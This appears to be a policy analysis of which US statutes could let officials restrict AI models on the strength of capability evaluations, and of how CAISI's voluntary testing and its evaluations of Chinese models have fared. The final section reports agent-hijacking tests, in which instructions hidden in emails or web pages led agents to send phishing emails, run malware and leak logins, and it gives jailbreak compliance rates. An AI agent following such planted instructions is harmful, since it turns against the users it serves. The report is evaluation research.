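Roberts, writing for six Justices, based the holding on an ordinary reading of the text. He reasoned that to regulate something does not normally mean to tax it, and that the government could not name any other statute in which it does. The same phrase in IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax. The neighbouring verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", all describe ways of controlling transactions rather than raising money.

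Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. That discussion takes up about seven of the opinion's 21 pages, and only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful and gave Roberts's reading of the text a majority, but they thought the doctrine unnecessary.

The majority's reasoning does little to weaken the legal case for an order against a model's foreign customers, and may strengthen it. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the central provision, which make 99 possible actions. In her view, 98 of these let the President penalize, restrict or control foreign commerce, and tariffs would have been the exception. Prohibiting the export of a model's weights is one of the 98. The Court also declined to set out the full limits of the power to regulate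 imports, and Roberts acknowledged that Presidents have regularly used IEEPA for purposes other than tariffs.

The major questions part of Roberts's opinion is more threatening, at least on its face. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting an earlier Justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He treated the lack of any earlier tariff under IEEPA as evidence against the President, and nobody had used the Act to license American AI models either. The stakes could also be high enough for the doctrine to apply. Those in the earlier cases he cited ranged from "billions of dollars in compliance costs" to $430 billion in cancelled student debt, and a worldwide ban on a leading model could plausibly cost billions.

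Only three Justices might apply the doctrine to an order about foreign access. Justice Kavanaugh, with Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that it has no place in foreign affairs cases, and Justice Kagan's group does not want to use it anywhere. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion also leaves the remaining three room not to apply it. He rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open the question for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

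A domestic licensing scheme would lose that advantage. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have joined major questions decisions in domestic cases, so as many as six Justices might demand clear authorisation before an agency could decide which models Americans may use. The scheme might also fail before the Justices reached that doctrine, because IEEPA's plain text requires a foreign interest in the property.

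### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. It can review only "covered transactions", which are usually deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A smaller stake in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data can also be covered if it brings a board seat, a say in major decisions or access to unpublished technical information.

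A leading AI developer would probably meet one of these descriptions, though the critical technology category is less certain to apply than its name suggests. Massey complains that BIS had still not defined the "emerging and foundational technologies" that form part of it. A developer may qualify more easily under sensitive personal data, because people share such data with chatbots.

The committee then examines the threat from the investor, the vulnerability that the deal creates and the consequences if someone exploits that vulnerability. If any of these is zero, there is no risk. A capability evaluation is useful evidence of the consequences, because a stake in a company matters more if its model can break into networks. It isn't evidence about the investor, so a high score on a cyber range would not justify blocking a pension fund that poses no threat.

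If there is a risk, the committee can suspend the deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping the investor away from the weights. The President can block or reverse a deal on credible evidence that it might impair national security. Bullock and colleagues counted six blocked deals between 2012 and July 2024, all with Chinese investors, three of them for companies that made semiconductors or chipmaking equipment. Massey also says the Biden administration made a Saudi Aramco venture fund with ties to China sell its shares in an AI chip start-up.

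This review applies only when there is a foreign investor. Massey gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which the committee decided was outside its jurisdiction because Musk is an American citizen, even though a Saudi prince was among the investors. Greenfield investments, in which an investor builds a new company in the United States, are also outside the committee's review. An order under this law changes who owns a company or sees its secrets, but it would not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model to the public.

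### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down electronic equipment. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President may close certain radio stations and devices, or hand control of them to the government, if he considers this necessary for national security or defence.

The difficulty is the definition of a device, which must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Ordinary processors meet the frequency requirement because they run at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation. The navigation requirement is harder to meet. It reflects a Cold War fear that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals.

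Bullock and colleagues say the definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centres that AI companies use, and they imagine the President closing those that run AI systems capable of aiding navigation. That reading seems generous to the government. It would also make navigation the relevant capability, so a test showing that a model could help someone make a nerve agent might justify the emergency but would not bring the data centre within the definition.

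Another subsection covers wire communications, so it might better fit a data centre's network connections. But it requires a state or threat of war, which no evaluation could establish. Using either power could also disrupt thousands of other services that run in the same data centre as the dangerous model. Bullock and colleagues call any use of the Act against AI "completely unprecedented".

### Restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act

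The Atomic Energy Act directly controls "Restricted Data", which it defines as all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not specify where the data must come from, so a physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home has arguably created Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

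Bullock and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced model might also produce restricted data, by drawing inferences from public sources. The Energy Department, which decides what counts as restricted data, already runs a permit system for access to it. The department could issue rules that treat models failing specified safety criteria as likely to produce restricted data, and require permits for them. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against practices that the department believes will violate the Atomic Energy Act.

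One important provision forbids communicating restricted data with "reason to believe such data will be utilized to injure the United States" or to give a foreign country an advantage. The government might struggle to prove that a company had this state of mind if its customers mostly want something other than restricted data. Any order that stopped a company from publishing a model or its answers would also face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens.

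### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If the head of a defence agency concludes that publishing an application or granting the patent would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks up to two years in prison.

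An evaluation could support such an order if a company tried to patent a training method. Suppose testers compared two models that differed only in that one was trained with the new method, and found that only that model could plan a network attack from start to finish. The agency would then have good evidence that publishing the method would spread a dangerous ability.

But the government cannot issue a secrecy order if a company never files a patent application, and AI developers can protect their training methods as trade secrets instead. Even a valid order would cover only the invention in the application. The company could probably keep selling access to the finished model, since the model's answers do not show customers how the company trained it.

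### The five laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What a test could help show | What the government could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over an unusual threat with a substantial foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | President | That the threat is unusual | A ban or licence requirement for foreign access or transfers | No hold on purely domestic use; the Berman Amendment |
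| CFIUS review | A covered foreign investment that might impair national security | The committee, then the President | How much damage foreign access could do | Conditions on the deal, or its suspension or reversal | Needs a foreign investor |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Proclaimed war or emergency, and a device suitable for long-range navigation | President | That the emergency is serious | Closure or government control of equipment | Wording made for radio |
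| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons that the government has not declassified | Energy Department; a court for an injunction | That the model produces such data | Permits, or an injunction against disclosure | First Amendment; proof of "reason to believe" |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application whose publication would harm security | Head of a defence agency | That the invention gives a dangerous ability | Secrecy and no patent | Needs a patent application |

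### A model that helps with nuclear weapon design

If a test shows that a model with its safeguards off gives useful help with designing a nuclear weapon, the Atomic Energy Act is the only one of the five laws whose trigger describes the result itself.

The Energy Department would have to review the answers one by one. Much of the basic physics of fission is declassified, so a model that explains it well is no different from a good textbook. The department would look for details that remain classified, or for a new solution to a problem that the government still treats as secret. How useful an answer is does not determine whether it is restricted, since a model might save a weapons team months of work by organising declassified material without producing any restricted data, or might produce a single restricted number that helped nobody.

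If some answers were restricted data, the testers' transcript would be classified even though it came from a commercial chatbot, and colleagues without clearance could no longer read it. Testers who sent it straight to the department would be unlikely to commit the offence described above, since they would have no reason to expect harm to the United States. Private testers may also be unable to tell whether a convincing answer is correct, and an official who confirmed that it was could disclose a secret by doing so.

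This secrecy would delay the sharing of a finding that needed to be shared quickly. The developer's engineers would want the exact prompts and answers to fix the model, but most would not be cleared to see either. The department might give them only a general warning or a list of subjects to block.

The biggest question for the developer is the legal status of the model's weights. If a model reliably produces restricted data, the government could argue that its weights are themselves "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Every copy would then need protection as a nuclear secret, and every engineer who handled one would need permission. The developer would answer that being able to work something out is different from having it written down, and that the government does not treat a physicist's brain as classified. This seems the better argument if the model reasons its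 way to the answer, but it is weaker if the model has memorised a leaked document. An ordinary capability test does not distinguish reasoning from memorisation, so the department would have to ask for another test or for the training data.

After the finding, the developer would at least know that its model could disclose weapons data, and could no longer say that it had no reason to expect this. If it then published the weights, the Attorney General would have a fairly good case for an injunction. The case would be much weaker if the developer kept the weights secure and added a filter that blocked nuclear questions, because the test with safeguards off would not show that any customer could get the data.

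In the one well-known attempt to stop publication under the Act, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had worked from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The decision shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the subject is nuclear weapons, but no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

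The other four laws would add little. IEEPA might help if a foreign weapons programme had been using the model, and weapons information is the kind most likely to fall outside the Berman Amendment's protection. Foreign investment review would matter only if a foreign investor was buying into the company. Section 606 would still apply only if a navigational device was involved, and the Invention Secrecy Act only if there was a patent application.

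A finding about biological weapons would give the government fewer legal powers to use, because restricted data has no biological equivalent. The nearest statutes that Bullock and colleagues discuss prohibit "knowingly" developing biological weapons or helping others to do so. They found no precedent for using those laws to block a technology that a third party might misuse.

### Whether courts would accept new uses of old statutes

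Those who favour flexible readings can point out that Congress wrote several of these laws for dangers it could not foresee. In his dissent in the tariff case, Kavanaugh argued that Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" on national security. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the detention of an enemy fighter under a law that authorised military force after the attacks of September 2001 but did not mention detention. The Court reasoned that detaining fighters is a normal part of war. By the same logic, cutting off a foreign military's access to a dangerous product is a normal part of economic sanctions, even if the product is new.

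Bullock and colleagues warned in 2024 that substantial AI legislation might be many months or years away. If an evaluation reveals an urgent danger before it passes, officials will have to rely on existing laws, however imperfect, or do nothing.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, took the opposite view in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models. They argued that using IEEPA or the Communications Act to subject American companies to mandatory review would stretch the laws in ways that courts would probably reject. They discussed the two Acts in only a few lines, but the text of the Acts supports their view. An American company offering a model to American customers does not involve the foreign property that IEEPA requires, and a model is not a radio beacon of the kind the Communications Act covers. Even Bullock and colleagues, who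 looked for every plausible power, thought that a President should not normally create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

Whether IEEPA supports an order therefore depends largely on how narrow the order is. Using it to bar a named foreign intelligence service from buying access would be close to what Presidents already do with sanctions, and a court would probably uphold it. An order against every foreign customer would be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why ordinary customers, such as a dentist in Canada, are part of the threat, and address how the Berman Amendment applies to millions of harmless conversations. Better evaluations might help the government make that case, for example by showing that ordinary customers can get past the safeguards. A ban on release to Americans would need a different law, because it lacks the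 foreign interest that IEEPA requires, and better evaluations would not change that.

Ball and Frazier identified another emergency power that a cyber evaluation might come closer to triggering. Under the Homeland Security Act, the government can draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently." They thought the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably count as a significant incident. But the incident must also be specific, and a general expectation that somebody will misuse a model does not identify one. If the government met that requirement, it could pay for vulnerability assessments and threat hunting at public bodies and private companies, but the developer could still release the model on schedule.

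## Voluntary testing and what keeps its findings from decision-makers, 2024 to 2026

An official who wants to use any of these powers needs evidence about the model. After President Trump ended compulsory reporting in January 2025, the government depended on developers' cooperation to test models before their release. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May 2026, but nothing ensured that its findings reached the officials who hold legal powers. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

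### The agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release, so the companies were apparently free to reject the suggestions.

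In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive quoted Lutnick complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and would also examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

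The testing continued after this change of tone. CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact in government. NIST (2025) expected it to work regularly with other Commerce bureaus, which include BIS. The narrower focus may have made CAISI's findings more useful under national security laws, since a result about discrimination would do little to help an official meet the conditions for using those laws.

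CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. The five companies did not include Meta or Amazon, which also develop advanced models. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements.

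The public knows very little about what those evaluations found. The announcement lists neither the models nor the results, and the total may include several evaluations of the same model. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two public evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describe the models' risks and test results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, these documents list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or it may have given the companies results that they did not publish.

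Within a week, even the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found no explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). People familiar with the matter said in a Wall Street Journal story that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

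### Who tested what under the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), dated 24 October 2024, set out the fullest plan for dividing this work. It assigned voluntary tests by subject and by level of secrecy.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | US AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
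| Biological and chemical weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan them; Energy to set up a pilot project |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | The same |
| Models acting on their own | US AI Safety Institute | Not assigned |

The instructions required the Energy Department to finish an initial nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department had to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its ability. The agencies planning classified biological and chemical tests had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

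NSM-25 also set out who should receive the results. An agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as classification allowed. If any agency determined that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and pass on advice about reducing the risk. Having one main contact made a company less likely to get conflicting instructions from different agencies, such as the NSA and the Energy Department. At least once a year, the institute also had to report to the President, through the national security adviser, on its findings and whether any fixes had worked.

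The determination that passage describes with the word "determines" led only to a conversation with the developer. It was not the kind of legal determination that lets an official use a power. NSM-25's testing provisions did not require anyone to compare a finding with the conditions for using an export control or emergency law. The closest requirement was for the Energy Department's own yearly assessment to recommend whether corrective action was necessary, including action to protect restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act.

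Four weeks later, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Energy Department (2024) listed its founding members as Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), which was one of them. MeriTalk reported that the subjects ranged from nuclear, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The founding list is strong on technical knowledge, but it omits the Treasury, which administers sanctions, and names Commerce without mentioning BIS.

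The earliest deadline in NSM-25's testing provisions was 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The next administration therefore had to carry out most of the plan, and it is unclear how much it did.

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. This fits the text of NSPM-11, most of which is about getting advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, from several suppliers, on terms that prevent a supplier from switching them off.

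President Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Secretary, and its published text mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods for White House review. The NSA must also work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to develop partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. But the memorandum's testing provisions seem designed mainly to check whether AI systems are secure and reliable enough for government use, rather than whether a commercial model is dangerous in other people's hands.

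The 30-day sharing rule, the single contact for developers and the yearly report to the President all lapsed with NSM-25. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which could contain replacements. Testing could continue because CAISI's agreements did not depend on NSM-25. The August 2024 agreements predated it, and all of the agreements rest on the companies' consent.

### Developers' choices and CAISI's resources

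The first obstacle is that CAISI can evaluate an unreleased model only if its developer hands it over. NSM-25 therefore made its goal of testing at least two models before release "subject to private sector cooperation". CAISI's agreements with developers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require a company to submit every major model, or how long before release it must do so. A developer might withhold its most worrying internal model, or submit a model so late that testers have only a few days.

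The companies have had reasons to cooperate. Government specialists know things about weapons that the companies don't, and OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. In one respect, voluntary testing also gives the government more than the DPA reporting rule would have. BIS planned to ask for the results of companies' own tests, while CAISI gets the model itself, often with its safeguards removed, and can run tests the company never thought of.

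CAISI's size limits how many of these tests it can run and how thoroughly. Published figures for its budget differ mostly because they count different things. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives the lowest, $10 million a year, which is CAISI's regular allocation. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across government. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), by Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives the highest, a total of about $30 million since 2024. Rasser does not break that total down, but three years at $10 million would produce it without the loan.

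The comparisons with Britain are also roughly consistent. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, which implies that AISI gets $80 million a year. Transformer's "almost six times" implies a little under $90 million, and Rasser's "roughly one-tenth" implies about $100 million if he was comparing yearly averages.

CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July 2026, by Rasser's count, so its 2026 funding comes to about $500,000 a person to cover salaries, computing and everything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* explains why even a larger budget might not solve the staffing problem. New PhDs frequently earn twice the federal pay cap at an AI company, senior researchers earn at least five times as much, and some own private-company shares that complicate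 government employment.

Staff are probably scarcer than computing power. AISI's full-length runs with Claude models cost about $85 each, so a hundred would cost only about $8,500. Building a realistic network and working out from the transcripts why a model failed both require experienced people. CAISI has some such people, and Transformer says its technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety.

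### Confidentiality and classification

Confidentiality terms can slow the transfer of a CAISI finding to an agency that holds a relevant power. NIST refused to release its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities", a spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The memoranda may well allow sharing across government, since NIST describes evaluators from other agencies taking part in tests under the 2026 agreements. But if the terms limit the use of results to research and product improvement, a BIS official who used them to restrict a company that had volunteered for testing could face a dispute about whether the government had broken its word.

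Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Congress aimed the Act mainly at leaks to outsiders, and CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so the Act seems unlikely to stop them from sharing such information with each other. Sending it to a department with no obvious need for it is riskier, and a cautious lawyer would want written authority first. The simplest solution is for the company to consent in advance, in the testing agreement.

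Freedom of information law matters mostly at a later step, when people outside the agency review an order. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government on a promise of privacy. A developer's technical documents and unreleased model easily fit the exemption. CAISI's own test score fits less well because the government produced it, though an agency could argue that the score reveals something about a secret product. The agency could also invoke other exemptions, such as those for classified records and internal deliberations.

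The nonprofit Protect Democracy has already tried this route. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the suit it filed on 1 September to obtain the administration's new voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) lists BIS among the defendants. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents concern the rules for testing, and someone seeking a particular model's results would probably have an even harder time.

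When a test examines whether a model helps with nuclear weapon design, for example, classification limits who can run the test and who can read the finding, even among the developer's own engineers. If the company later challenges an order in court, a judge can examine classified evidence privately, but the company's lawyers may have to respond to a summary of it.

The government could still share findings despite these obstacles by negotiating consent, writing an unclassified version of each result and obtaining security clearances for a few people at each company. NSM-25 required agencies to share results with the institute. Since its repeal, sharing depends more on personal relationships between offices.

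### Findings that nobody has to act on

A finding that reaches the right office can still have no effect, because no statute establishes CAISI or gives its results legal weight. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to it. If CAISI told BIS that a new model could carry out a network attack unaided, BIS could lawfully do nothing. BIS could also restrict a model without consulting CAISI. A larger budget would not remove this obstacle, which arises after a finding is transferred and before an agency makes a determination.

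Rasser treats the evaluator and the authority to act as separate problems. If an agency can test but cannot act, the government has to use emergency tools poorly suited to the problem, while authority without a credible tester leads to orders that no validated finding supports. That seems right, although solving either problem would still help. An official using an imperfect export control law would make better decisions with a good technical assessment.

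CAISI's weak legal position also makes it easy to reshape. Lutnick changed its name and priorities in 2025 without asking Congress. A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 would write its role into law.

CAISI's staff have also had little say in officials' decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in June 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and then delayed and approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. If that account is accurate, evidence existed in June but officials gave more weight to other things, so a lack of evidence was not the main problem.

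### The halt to public reports

In early June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. The Hindustan Times' reprint, which relies on unnamed sources, describes a contest for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security, and the order favored their position. Some other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing could slow innovation, whoever ran it. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

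There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and a description of an unrepaired jailbreak is practically a set of instructions. Test questions also have to stay private, as DualChem's do. Publishing the NSA's threshold might reveal what the agency can and cannot do. Companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expected the flaws to be reported in the news.

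Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise and said the risk of adversaries stealing American technology could not be ignored. But he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open results help other researchers and because its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd's letter came before the congressional questions about the halt that the Associated Press dates to August.

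The security arguments support withholding details much better than they support withholding every assessment. AISI published Mythos Preview's success rate, the number of attempts and the limits of its simulated network without giving anyone a usable attack. A summary like that would let outside specialists notice a weak test before an official relied on it. The strongest argument for a complete halt was that a brief one would keep CAISI and the agencies carrying out the order from contradicting each other in public while they settled their roles. By November, CAISI had still not resumed publication, which makes that argument much less convincing.

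### Changing directors and a line to the White House

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. An acting director with another full-time job is in a weak position to insist that a cabinet secretary read a test report before making a decision.

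The centre changed its name to CAISSI in the autumn, probably because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The White House announced the order in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) under the heading "The Era of Super Intelligence".

A change in reporting lines may matter more. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The officials' account fits a plan, reported in October, to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

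President Trump had meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, with nobody from the Commerce Department.

Supporters of the closer tie think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also shorten the path from test to order, since findings could go directly to the President's staff without first passing through NIST and the Commerce Department. The task force might also need the centre, because its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims itself. He said "We're not just going to sit around and wait" in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House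 AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the industry. In the longer version of the Associated Press story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government tests would still have if companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators.

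Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish its findings. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes detailed results. The greater danger in the American arrangement is its informality. If a tester briefs a White House aide by phone and the aide then calls the Commerce Secretary, there may be no record of what the test found, how uncertain it was or whether anyone changed it on the way. A court or congressional committee that later wanted to know why the government had restricted a model would have to rely on the memories of those involved.

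## Evaluations of Chinese models and the powers over purchases and imports

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without any company's consent, because anyone can download them. Partly for that reason, its most detailed public findings are about Chinese models. The White House had also asked for some of this work in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

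The laws on government purchases and on technology from foreign adversaries seem like a good place to try using AI capability evaluations. They already let officials exclude products they consider insecure, and CAISI tested security, among other things.

### CAISI's findings

CAISI published the first of these evaluations on 30 September 2025. It compared, on 19 benchmarks, three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models.

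CAISI's security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio. An agency deciding whether to install the model would also want the underlying rates, since the ratio could mean roughly 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

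CAISI also applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American models to 8%.

Hijacking harms whoever is using the model, so it is a direct reason for an agency not to install it. Jailbreaking mainly endangers outsiders, because the user is the one trying to do harm. Removing a model that would help write malware therefore does little for a department whose staff don't want to write any.

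The later evaluations covered less ground, and only one of them repeated the hijacking tests.

| Model and developer | Published | A cyber result, with an American comparison | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | 40% on the Cybench benchmark; GPT-5 got 73.5% | No hijacking or jailbreak results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% of hard capture-the-flag tasks; GPT-5.5 got 71% | No hijacking or jailbreak results |
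| GLM-5.2, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | July 2026 | 21% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview got 57% | No successful hijacks with public attacks; no refusals on ten exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026, with Britain's AISI | 32% on ExploitBench; one complete run in ten of "The Last Ones" | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at exploit development |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. It also had few users, and a month after its release it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

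For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated how far the model lagged behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested about two. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and included private ones, so its estimate is probably more reliable. However, the lag is almost irrelevant to whether an agency can safely install the model.

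CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested security again and found better results than for DeepSeek. The testers picked the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, but none of the selected attacks succeeded in the final test. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, but it never refused exploit development tasks presented as technical work with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy.

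The 2025 evaluation found that particular DeepSeek models were easy to hijack. An official who had read only that evaluation might have concluded the same about Chinese models in general, but GLM-5.2 shows that the finding does not apply to all of them and that it could become out of date within a year.

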